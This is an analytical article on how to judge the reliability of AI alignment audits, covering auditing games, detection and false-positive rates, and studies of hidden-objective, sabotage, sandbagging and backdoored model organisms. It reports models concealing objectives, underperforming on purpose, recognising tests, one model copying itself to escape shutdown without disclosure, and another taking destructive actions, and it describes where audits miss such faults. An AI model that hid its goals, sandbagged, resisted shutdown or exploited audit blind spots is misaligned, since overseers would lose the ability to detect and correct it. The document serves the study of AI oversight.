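# Statistical evidence standards for relying on alignment audits

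## What an alignment audit is and how auditing games test it

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not intend, including ones that ordinary testing would not reveal. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), an early exercise of this kind by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the term for investigations into hidden objectives. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, used it more broadly in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) to cover any worrying goal or tendency, such as a habit of flattering users or of writing code that passes its tests without doing what the user wanted. At the end of an audit, the auditor gives a verdict, flagging the model as faulty or passing it as clean, sometimes with a credence (the probability the auditor assigns to the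 model being faulty).

Developers have begun to cite these verdicts as evidence of safety. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and to monitor other AI agents, so a model that worked against the company could damage the next generation of models. The company's published case that this is unlikely rests partly on its pre-release audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used an auditing game to test how reliable those audits are. An auditing game is a blind test in which auditors examine models whose faults only the organisers know.

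### What auditors examine

Chatbots need audits because of how developers train them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. The reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so a chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes instead of learning to be useful. The two kinds of chatbot may answer most questions identically, and a tester who checks only whether the answers are good cannot tell them apart. Anthropic describes the danger as deploying systems that are "right for the wrong reasons".

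Much of an audit still concerns behaviour, but auditors actively search for problems. In the procedure that Treutlein and colleagues describe, an automated agent called Petri tests the model in invented situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then reviews the reports and the most suspicious transcripts. Auditors may also write the first words of the model's reply, so that the model continues a confession it would not have started, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to be discreet may not apply.

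Auditors can also examine training data, since an unwanted behaviour may come from particular documents. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. The alignment chapter of one of Anthropic's cards includes a training data review alongside reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal use and an automated behavioural audit.

Auditors with access to a model's weights can also examine its internals. A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of something specific, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity down into components that people can try to interpret one by one. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated that it registered these actions as transgressions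 while taking them. From a transcript alone, the same actions could have looked like clumsiness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists adversarial auditing, alongside fixed test sets and monitoring.

### Why nobody can check the verdict on a real model

When an audit of a new model finds nothing, either the model has no fault of the kind in question or the auditor missed it, and the report is the same in both cases. If the auditor flags a problem, other people can check the transcript to judge whether the model really did, for example, delete files or write a false report. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* describes this as a difference between precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and auditors can estimate it on any model by following up what they find. Recall is the share of real problems that the audit finds.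 Calculating it requires a full list of the model's problems, which no one has for a real model.

Deployment reveals some of a model's faults, but only after release. Marks suggests testing auditors on models whose problems were discovered this way, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. The idea is sensible, but the tests would be biased because they would include only faults that somebody noticed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer lacks when deciding whether to release a model.

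The model may also recognise the test. METR expects that models can tell when an evaluation scenario is artificial, and a model that behaves well only in such scenarios would pass the audit and then misbehave once deployed. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a key assumption behind model evaluation is that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment at all. The paper presents the auditing game as a way to stress-test that assumption.

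### How a game supplies the missing answer

The idea of an auditing game goes back to a 2021 proposal for automating audits. The proposal built on an exercise in which one interpretability researcher altered a neural network and another had to work out what had changed. In the proposed game, an attacker modifies a language model so that it violates an agreed specification, an auditor who knows nothing about the modification describes what is wrong, and a judge with full information scores the description. The plan was for a language model to take over as auditor once people had learned to play the game well.

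Later games kept the three roles but mostly renamed them. The red team builds each test model by training an existing model further until it has the chosen fault. The result is called a model organism because researchers can study it under controlled conditions, as biologists study mice. For example, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained new models on what remained. The new models then committed sabotage without being instructed to.

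The red team has to confirm that the fault took hold, because the game is only useful if the correct answer is known. Treutlein and colleagues tested their models on tasks held out of training. All three saboteurs sometimes committed blatant sabotage on these tasks, and the two benign models never did. A fault that consists of not doing something is harder to confirm. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that conceal their abilities during tests. They gave each faulty model a password that restored its full performance, so that the red team could prove the ability was there all along.

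To measure false alarms as well, the game needs clean controls, which are test models without the fault the auditors are looking for. The red team may make these controls harder to recognise by adding distractor behaviours, which are harmless oddities such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

The blue team then receives the models, but an information barrier keeps it from learning how the red team trained them or which are faulty. In the game of Taylor and colleagues, the blue team was not allowed to try to deduce which original model each test model came from, because comparing a test model with its original would have revealed the answer. It also could not argue from comparisons between test models, since a real auditor would have only one untrusted model to judge. Auditors also work under time limits. Treutlein's auditor had two hours for five models, while Taylor's blue team had between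 40 and 160 person-hours for each stage, not counting preparation beforehand.

At the end of the game, the blue team submits its verdicts and someone compares them with the answer key. In Taylor's game, a referee did this, enforced the rules, and judged whether the evidence supported the verdicts. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the red team graded the auditors' reports itself, which is simpler but leaves the grading to people with a stake in the result.

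### The four outcomes and the rates they define

A test model is either faulty or clean, and the auditor either flags it or passes it. For example, a hypothetical series of games might use 50 models, of which 10 are faulty.

| | Auditor flags the model | Auditor passes it as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty model** | 8 (detections) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| **Clean model** | 4 (false positives) | 36 (correct passes) | 40 |
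| **Total** | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty models that the auditor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The auditor misses the other two, so the miss rate is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the auditor flags, here 4 of 40, or 10%. Specificity is the share of clean models that pass, here 90%. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged models that are clean, which divides the same 4 models by the 12 flagged and gives a third.

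The base rate is the probability, before any audit, that a model of this kind is faulty. In the table it is 10 in 50, or 20%. The organisers of an auditing game set this number. Three of Treutlein's five models were saboteurs, and two of the five in Taylor's main game were sandbagging. These proportions are convenient for testing auditors, but they are not evidence of how likely a developer's next model is to have a hidden objective, which has to be estimated from other sources.

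Credences can be entered in the table only after someone has chosen a cut-off. An auditor who puts 60% on a model being faulty has flagged it if the cut-off is 50% and passed it if the cut-off is 90%. Lowering the cut-off can only add flags, so it tends to raise both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Organisers therefore need to choose it before they see the results. Taylor and colleagues set two cut-offs in advance, requiring for an outright win a credence of at least 90% for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every benign one.

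### Deciding whether a model is faulty, and naming the fault

The term "auditing game" covers two different tasks. Taylor and Treutlein asked the auditor to decide whether each model was faulty. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the auditors were given one model, knew that something was wrong with it, and had to find out what.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also uses the naming task. It is a collection of 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties or a tendency to argue against AI regulation. Their training discourages them from confessing when asked. An automated auditor talks to a model, submits up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if another language model judges that one of the guesses is correct. The auditor succeeded in about 37% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in more than half with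 the best tools.

Those percentages are naming scores, not detection rates, and they do not belong in the table above because AuditBench has no clean models with which to fill in the lower row. Nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the tenth is right, so an auditor that raised ten suspicions about every model could do well on AuditBench and be useless for deciding which models to release. A naming score can also make an auditor look worse than it is, because a developer might reasonably hold a model back after a well-founded alarm even if nobody has yet identified the cause.

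An auditor can make the correct decision without understanding what is wrong with the model. If an auditor flags a faulty model because of a harmless oddity, that counts as a detection in the table, but the auditor will also flag the next clean model that has the same oddity. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the blue team to support each accusation with evidence, which the referee scored.

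Real audits combine the two tasks, because the auditor does not know whether there is a fault or what kind of fault it would be. Treutlein's auditor at least knew to look for sabotage. This helps considerably because, as Marks observes, almost all the work of auditing goes into finding the right hypothesis, and testing it is comparatively easy. A detection rate from a game in which the auditor knows the kind of fault in advance is therefore likely to be too high for an audit that starts without that knowledge. The size of the difference is hard to estimate without running both kinds of game on the same models.

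### The audit's error rates and the conclusion about one model

Detection and false-positive rates are specific to an auditing procedure, including its people, tools and time limit, and to the kind of fault being audited. Changing the procedure changes the rates, even on the same models. In the auditing game run by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs. The human researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that the agent had scored as most worrying.

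Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" based on its automated behavioural audit. That result describes how one model performed, and does not show how often the same audit would have given a good score to a model with a well-hidden fault.

In its review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's other claim, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of that kind. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about the assessment's sensitivity, partly because the model might have recognised the tests, and partly because minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed had turned up elsewhere.

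Drawing a conclusion about one model from an auditor's error rates also requires the base rate, which is the proportion of all models that are faulty. In the invented example, the auditor catches 80% of faulty models, but only 8 of the 12 models it flags are faulty. If faulty models were rarer, a smaller proportion of the flagged models would be faulty, even though the auditor would still catch 80% of faulty models.

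A developer relies on an audit when its verdict changes whether or how the developer deploys a model. Treutlein's auditor classified all five models correctly, but five is a very small sample. Taylor and colleagues, with ten model organisms and a single blue team, wrote that they could not estimate detection rates or offer statistical guarantees. What record in such games would justify releasing a model because it passed an audit? The answer has to specify how many models the auditor must judge, how many of them must be clean, what error rates are acceptable, and how accurate the credences must be.

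## What counts as detecting a misaligned model

Published auditing games report success rates from 10% to 100%, partly because their organisers counted results differently. To compare two of these rates, or apply one to a new model, readers need to know what the organisers accepted as a detection, which models they averaged over, and how much access and working time the auditors had.

### Four human teams and one hidden objective

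The hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 game concerned the reward models used in training. The red team invented 52 errors that these models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. The team used machine-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five as a test. The finished model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Since the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly give them high scores, the red team concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The model's answers at first revealed this objective openly, so the red team also trained it to hide its reasons.

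Four blue teams then investigated the model. After an open-ended period, the organisers gave every team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of anything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and produce the list of 52.

Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors, then either reading the list there or asking the model for all its information on the subject. On the quickest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious components. Anthropic later found them just as well through an ordinary search of the training data with the same phrase the researcher had used as a prompt.

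The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed to identify the objective. Training data clearly helped the other three, but the size of the effect can't be measured from this game, because the only team without the data may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, and adds that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real model's fault.

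Three out of four teams succeeded, but every team knew beforehand that the model was faulty, so just calling it faulty would have been correct but uninformative. A team would also have failed if it had reported only that the model slipped chocolate into sushi and gave evasive reasons for it. However, the organisers made the task easier by giving every team a genuine symptom, which a real auditor would have to find and recognise as important.

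The result is based on four teams, all of which audited the same model. It gives some idea of how often a team of Anthropic researchers would explain this model's behaviour, but almost no idea of how often they would succeed with a model that had a different objective.

### Automated auditors on the same model

Human teams can play a given game only once, because they are no longer blind after they learn the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided this problem by giving the same model to an AI agent, which they could restart as often as they liked with no memory of earlier attempts. The agent had tools much like the human teams' for chatting with the model, analysing data and inspecting internals, and it had to find both the root cause and the specific behaviours. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’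 to test for AI misalignment*, the agent found the root cause in 10–13% of single runs. When a "super-agent" combined the findings of several runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

Repeated runs should improve detection somewhat. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives 41% for five runs with *p* at 10%, and 43% for four runs with *p* at 13%. The formula assumes that the runs do not share a blind spot, and it leaves out the work of recognising the one correct report among several wrong ones. A developer that plans to run the agent once should use the single-run figure. It can use the pooled figure only if its real audits will pool several runs in the same way.

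Both figures are success rates over repeated runs on a single model, so neither is a share of models. More runs would make the estimate for that model more precise but would not test the agent on others. A separate red-teaming agent from the same project, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of the 10 behaviours that Bricken and colleagues had implanted in test models. This result is closer to a detection rate because it covers different behaviours, although ten is a small number. The two agents had different targets and tasks, so comparing 70% with 42% does not show that the red-teaming agent is the better auditor.

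### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to run the test on many models. They made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of the hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model gives uniformly positive feedback only to Anthropic researchers, and another hides coded messages about AI welfare in its output only when its task looks like producing synthetic data.

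The 56 models cover fourteen behaviours in four versions each, because the researchers combined two ways of instilling a behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. To teach concealment, the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model remove them from the replies. Some models trained only on the cleaned replies, and the rest trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

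Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor and told it that someone had planted a behaviour. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted its guesses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge. They tested 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set. These runs carry less information than single runs on 896 separate models would.

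The agent named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best set of tools. That set included a helper model that writes up to 100 varied document openings. The audited model continues each one as plain text, outside the chat format, and the agent reads the results. The 35.5% figure comes from the current version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained some of the models after finding an error in their training data. The summary that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026 gave the earlier figure of about 37%.

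### How the definition of a hit changes the score

AuditBench instructs its judge to reject vague or general observations. This is stricter than the yes-or-no verdict that Treutlein and colleagues asked for, but allowing ten guesses makes the test more lenient. Suppose an auditor made ten independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right. At least one would match in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of runs, which is more than the default agent's 35.5%. Real guesses are neither random nor independent, so this calculation doesn't estimate how much the ten-guess rule inflates scores, but it does show that an auditor could score 35.5% without ever strongly suspecting anything. The rule is harmless for comparing tools, because every tool benefits from it, but a developer deciding on a release would need to know how often the auditor's first guess was right.

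A strict criterion can also fail to count useful work. One AuditBench model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Agents that received summaries of test conversations read about this escalation but interpreted it as sycophancy, and failed. A human reviewer who read "sycophancy" in the agent's report and opened the transcripts might have spotted the real pattern in minutes. Llama also had faults before anyone trained it to be PRISM-4, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. The judge scores a miss when an agent reports one of those faults, even though the report is true of the model.

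Requiring auditors to name the hidden behaviour has one advantage over asking only whether a model is faulty, because auditors then get no credit for noticing an unrelated flaw. The error in AuditBench's training data produced such a flaw. In the first set of models, many of those trained with KTO did not stop at the end of their answers and went on to invent the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost all of them from KTO models. If auditors had only needed to say whether each model was faulty, they could have scored detections by noticing the invented messages, without learning anything about the hidden behaviours.

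Organisers can avoid part of the problem by scoring the same reports in several ways. Using information already in the reports, they could record whether the auditor flagged the model, whether its first guess was right, whether any guess was right, and whether its evidence would have led a competent reader to the fault. The criterion that matters for reliance is the one that corresponds to the developer's decision, and the organisers have to choose it in advance, like the cut-off for credences.

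### How the mix of models changes the overall rate

AuditBench's overall figures average over groups of models that differ greatly in difficulty. Averaged across the tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and trained on cleaned replies only, while the hardest learned from example conversations and trained with KTO.

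If a suite contained only these two groups and a share *w* of its models were easy, the overall rate would be *w* × 51.3% + (1 − *w*) × 22.2%.

| Easy models in the suite | Hard models in the suite | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 25.1% |

The auditor is the same in every row, but the organiser can nearly double the reported rate by choosing the mix of models. The organiser may do this unintentionally, since easy models are also easier to make.

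A better auditor can even score lower than a worse one if their suites differ in difficulty. A hypothetical second auditor that succeeds on 55% of easy models and 26% of hard ones would score 31.8% overall on a suite with 20% easy models. The first auditor has a lower success rate on both kinds of model, but it scores 45.5% because 80% of the models in its suite are easy.

A developer cannot correct for this by reweighting the groups to match its own model, because it does not know which group its model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point about AuditBench, noting that nobody knows which way of training test models best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future models. Reporting the rate for the group with the lowest detection rate avoids this problem. If the new model resembles any group in the suite, or any mixture of them, the auditor's true detection rate on it is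 at least that lowest rate, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest component. The true rate may, however, be below the overall rate. The lower bound also depends on the test models resembling models with real faults.

The choice also affects which tools a developer adopts. The best set of tools in AuditBench raised the overall rate by 22.5 percentage points, but it worked mainly on models trained on synthetic documents, succeeding in 86.6% of runs on the group trained on cleaned replies and 82.6% on the KTO group. Since the four groups are of equal size, its average on the other two was about 31%. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve additional tool sets made the agent worse. A developer that looked only at the overall rates would adopt the new tools and believe its audits had become much more sensitive,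 but if its models resembled the hardest group, the audits would be about as sensitive as before.

The weakest group's detection rate can be misleading on its own. If organisers divide the results finely enough, some group will score badly by chance, so they should define the groups in advance and keep them large. The weakest group may also consist of faults that hardly matter. AuditBench, for example, includes both a model that grows too cheerful and one with a secret loyalty to a foreign government, and missing the first is much less serious than missing the second. For a release decision, the most useful figure is probably the lowest detection rate among the groups whose faults would be serious enough to stop the release, reported alongside the overall rate.

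### Access, tools and effort

The human teams' results in Anthropic's game show that an audit's success may depend heavily on whether auditors can read the training data. Outside auditors who can only chat with a model should not cite the success of teams that had the data as evidence for their own audit. The same applies to a company's own auditors if they have less access or time to audit new models than those teams had.

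However, additional access does not reliably help. On one AuditBench model that argues against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the text-completion tool. But when the agent had text completion without the helper model, it ignored the tool in two-thirds of runs and scored about the same overall as an agent without it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A test of the tool alone would have shown that it produces good evidence, but would have revealed little about audits by an agent that seldom uses it.

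Some tools made the results worse. Altering the model's internal activity in an attempt to make it more honest lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Access to summaries of conversations run by Petri, the automated auditor, reduced the overall rate to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. With the summaries, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and used much of that questioning to check ideas from Petri.

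For this reason, a list of the auditor's tools is not enough to show which audits a detection rate applies to. The organisers need to test the whole procedure as the developer will use it. AuditBench used a small model on a limited budget as its auditor, and expects that further work would improve the results. A real audit with a stronger model, more runs and human reviewers might detect far more, but the developer would have to demonstrate that in a game with those resources.

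### The share of conversations in which a model misbehaves

Developers also report alignment audit results as percentages that are not detection rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits of Beam, the first openly released model from the AI company Reflection. An auditing agent put Beam through 16 invented scenarios, 20 times each. Each scenario gave Beam an ordinary task and a chance to weaken some control over itself, such as by disabling a scheduled shutdown. The task never required this. The agent graded each transcript from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation). Reflection discarded some audits, including those in which Beam appeared to recognise the test, and reported the percentage of the rest that were graded 7 or higher, which it calls the elicitation rate.

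Beam's elicitation rate was 0 for both resisting shutdown and subverting oversight, 0.1 for tampering with evaluations, and 0.3 for unauthorised persistence (continuing to run, or copying itself, without permission). These figures measure how often Beam misbehaved, but auditors cannot calculate a detection rate from them because they do not know in advance whether or how a real model is misaligned.

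The average elicitation rate across a suite of models can differ widely from the share of models an auditor flags. In one hypothetical suite of ten faulty models, each misbehaves in 10% of test conversations. An auditor who holds 50 independent conversations with a model will see at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and will probably flag all ten. In a second suite of ten faulty models, one misbehaves in every conversation and the other nine never misbehave in the scenarios the auditor chose. The average elicitation rate is again 10%, but the auditor flags only one model.

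AuditBench measures both whether a model displays a behaviour and whether an auditor can identify it. To confirm that the training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour and counted how often the model displayed it. All 56 models displayed their trained behaviour more often than the original Llama did. The default auditing agent, which did not know what to look for, still failed to name the behaviour in almost two-thirds of its runs.

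An elicitation rate depends on the mix of scenarios, just as a detection rate depends on the mix of models. All of Beam's unauthorised persistence came from one of three scenarios, and without that scenario the reported rate would have been zero. When Beam learned that a permanent shutdown would interrupt its work, it began copying itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish, and did not disclose this. If Reflection discarded none of the 60 audits, the reported rate of 0.3 means that Beam broke the rule in about 18 of the 20 audits of that scenario.

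A low elicitation rate can also accompany a serious fault. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand would do so about a thousand times in a million conversations with users. The misbehavior would have a 27% chance of appearing at least once in an audit of 320 conversations, assuming the model behaved the same way in the test as in use. Even a rate of zero needs interpretation. Several of the models that Reflection compared with Beam scored zero in the copying scenario because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A more capable model with the same inclinations might notice and copy itself.

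## False positives and clean control models

A detection rate is evidence of an auditor's skill only if it is higher than the auditor's false-positive rate, the share of clean models that the auditor flags. An auditor who flags every model has a detection rate of 100%, but the verdicts are worthless because the auditor could have given them without examining the models. An auditor who tosses a coin for each model will flag about half of the faulty models and about half of the clean ones.

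The same comparison determines how much a developer learns when a model passes. Suppose one auditor flags 90% of faulty models and 90% of clean ones. It passes 10% of each, so a pass gives no evidence about whether a model is faulty. A second auditor flags 60% of faulty models and 5% of clean ones, so it passes 40% of faulty models and 95% of clean ones. A pass from the second auditor is some evidence that a model is clean, even though the first auditor catches more of the faulty models.

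### Naming games and chance hits

If every model in a game is faulty, there are no clean models to flag by mistake, so organisers cannot calculate a false-positive rate, however many such games they run. Anthropic's 2025 game and AuditBench both have this limitation. Taylor and Bloom, who helped run the sandbagging game, note that the Anthropic game had a blinded blue team but no benign models, while an earlier study, Poser, had benign models but no blinded team. Poser used 648 models trained to be either benign or malicious.

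The lack of clean models matters even when organisers only want to know whether an auditor can name a fault. AuditBench's agent works on the assumption that someone has planted a behaviour and may submit ten guesses, so it would presumably submit guesses about a clean model too. Some would match a behaviour on the answer list by luck. An auditor that had memorised the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed in 71% of runs (10/14) without querying the model, whereas the best set of tools in AuditBench scored 58.0%. The list is now public, so it could be in a later auditing model's training data.

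Organisers could measure chance hits by running the same auditor, with the same instructions and the same limit of ten guesses, on models without a planted behaviour. The judge would then compare the guesses with each of the 14 behaviours. The chance-hit rate for flattery would be the share of these runs in which at least one guess matched flattery. It would probably be high, because ordinary chatbots often flatter their users and a suspicious auditor will notice. The rate for hiding coded messages about AI welfare in synthetic data would be much lower, because hardly any auditor would guess that by accident.

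With these rates, organisers could correct the naming scores. If the auditor really finds the behaviour with probability *d*, and otherwise hits it by chance with probability *c*, its success rate is *s* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*c*, so *d* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Suppose an auditor names flattery in 50% of runs on the flattering models, and its chance-hit rate for flattery is 30%. Then it really found the behaviour in about 29% of runs. If it names the coded messages in 20% of runs with a chance-hit rate of 1%, it really found them in about 19%. Lucky guesses therefore account for most of the 30-point gap between the two behaviours. The correction assumes that the auditor guesses the same way on a faulty model as on a clean one, which may not hold if a strong lead makes it stop guessing.

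Organisers could make an easier estimate, without new models, by having the judge compare each existing report with the 13 behaviours that the audited model does not have. This would show how easily ten guesses match a wrong answer. It would not show whether the auditor would have reported a problem in a clean model, because the auditor would have examined only faulty ones.

### The sandbagging game

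The game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025 tested for both misses and false alarms. It was a joint project of Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging is a practical concern because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs.

The red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks the blue team would judge them on: reasoning puzzles, programming, computer-security challenges, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their ability by imitating a weaker model, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on the security challenges. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task once the red team had unlocked the model.

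The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were clean. The rules did not allow a clean model to score more than five points below the model it was made from on any task in the game. Taylor and colleagues set this limit because they had no reliable way to tell a model that has lost an ability from one that is hiding it. Training lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on the security challenges by around ten points, so the red team withdrew that task for both. The referee also inspected the red team's methods and the models' transcripts, and could reject a clean model that showed signs of bad intent.

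The red team tried to make the clean models look suspicious within these rules. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, while Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned. Oak had the same habits as Baobab, so the blue team could not treat those habits as proof that a model was clean. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team also had the original Llama model, labelled as benign, for comparison.

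In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers, in the hope that a sandbagger would improve more than a clean model. The organisers did not reveal the phase one results before phase two. To win outright, the blue team had to meet the credence cut-offs for all five models and support each accusation with evidence that the referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

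The blue team lost both phases. In phase one, it flagged Oak and all three clean models, and reported that only Cedar should be deployed. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because although it rightly suspected sandbagging on the security challenges, it was more confident about the reasoning puzzles, where Oak was not sandbagging. In phase two, a single correct demonstration restored Cedar's performance, and the blue team caught it. The team also cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak after running out of time to train it on the security challenges.

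The table also includes an earlier trial game with five simpler models, in which the red team made only a token effort and the clean models had no distractor behaviours.

| | Sandbagging models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial game** | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 4 of 5 |
| **Final game, phase one** | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 5 |
| **Final game, phase two** | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 |

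The detection rate is 50% in every row, so that column alone does not show that the blue team went from four correct verdicts to one. In phase one it flagged clean models at twice the rate of sandbagging ones, so if these rates held in general, a flag would have been evidence that a model was clean. With only two sandbagging models and three clean ones, the percentages are too rough to generalize from, but they do describe how badly the audit went.

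### Why the blue team raised false alarms

Each of the blue team's methods produced false alarms. An automated agent read Baobab's answers to the science questions, judged the model's 49.9% accuracy suspiciously close to half, and interpreted its garbled arithmetic as deliberate. The team also tried a range of prompts, some unrelated to the task, and many raised the scores of clean models as much as those of sandbaggers. Double negatives set off the deception probes. Maple's probe scores also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison after the game with a larger, more varied set.

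Training the models also produced false alarms. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions after training on one demonstration, and the blue team mistook this for a hidden ability. The trusted Llama had gained ten points on some of the reasoning puzzles in the same way. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that this kind of training removes sandbagging reliably but detects it less reliably, because clean models also improve.

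Taylor and colleagues infer from the trial game that false alarms are much easier to avoid when clean models have no distractor behaviours. This is probably right, but distractors cannot explain every false alarm, because the blue team flagged Yew, which had none. The team became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. The labelled copy of the same model might have repeated them too, but the team expected the test models to be more capable. The two games also used different models, and the red team tried harder in the second. To isolate the effect of a distractor, organisers would have to give the same auditor the same clean model with and without it.

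### Choosing clean controls

The false-positive rate depends on which clean models the organisers include, just as the detection rate depends on which faulty models they include. Three kinds of clean control model reveal different kinds of false alarm.

| Control | False alarms it can reveal | False alarms it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Untouched model** | Those the audit raises about any ordinary model | Those caused by further training |
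| **Harmless fine-tune, matched to the faulty model** | Those caused by side effects of the training | Those caused by harmless habits that the training does not produce |
| **Model with distractors** | Those caused by harmless oddities | Those caused by oddities the red team did not think of |

An untouched model is one that the organisers have not trained further. It takes little work to prepare, and it can reveal serious problems with an audit, as the false alarm about Yew did. But if all the clean models are untouched and all the faulty ones have had extra training, an auditor can give perfect verdicts just by recognising traces of that training. That auditor would flag every commercial chatbot, because developers train all of them further before release. Taylor and colleagues added distractors partly to prevent the blue team from winning this way.

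To make a matched fine-tune, organisers repeat the faulty model's training without the part that instils the fault. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this for models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. It created about 800 backdoored models by mixing poisoned examples into the training data, and for every configuration it also trained a control on the same data without them. Matched controls would also have helped with the AuditBench models that went on to write the user's next message. The controls would probably have had the same defect, so an auditor who reacted to it would have flagged them too.

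None of the clean models in the sandbagging game was matched in this sense. Both sandbaggers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the three clean models came from other models. Anyone who recognised the Llama model could have separated the two groups without finding any sandbagging. The rules forbade the blue team from working out which original models the red team had used, but an automated detector might pick up the difference without its designers noticing.

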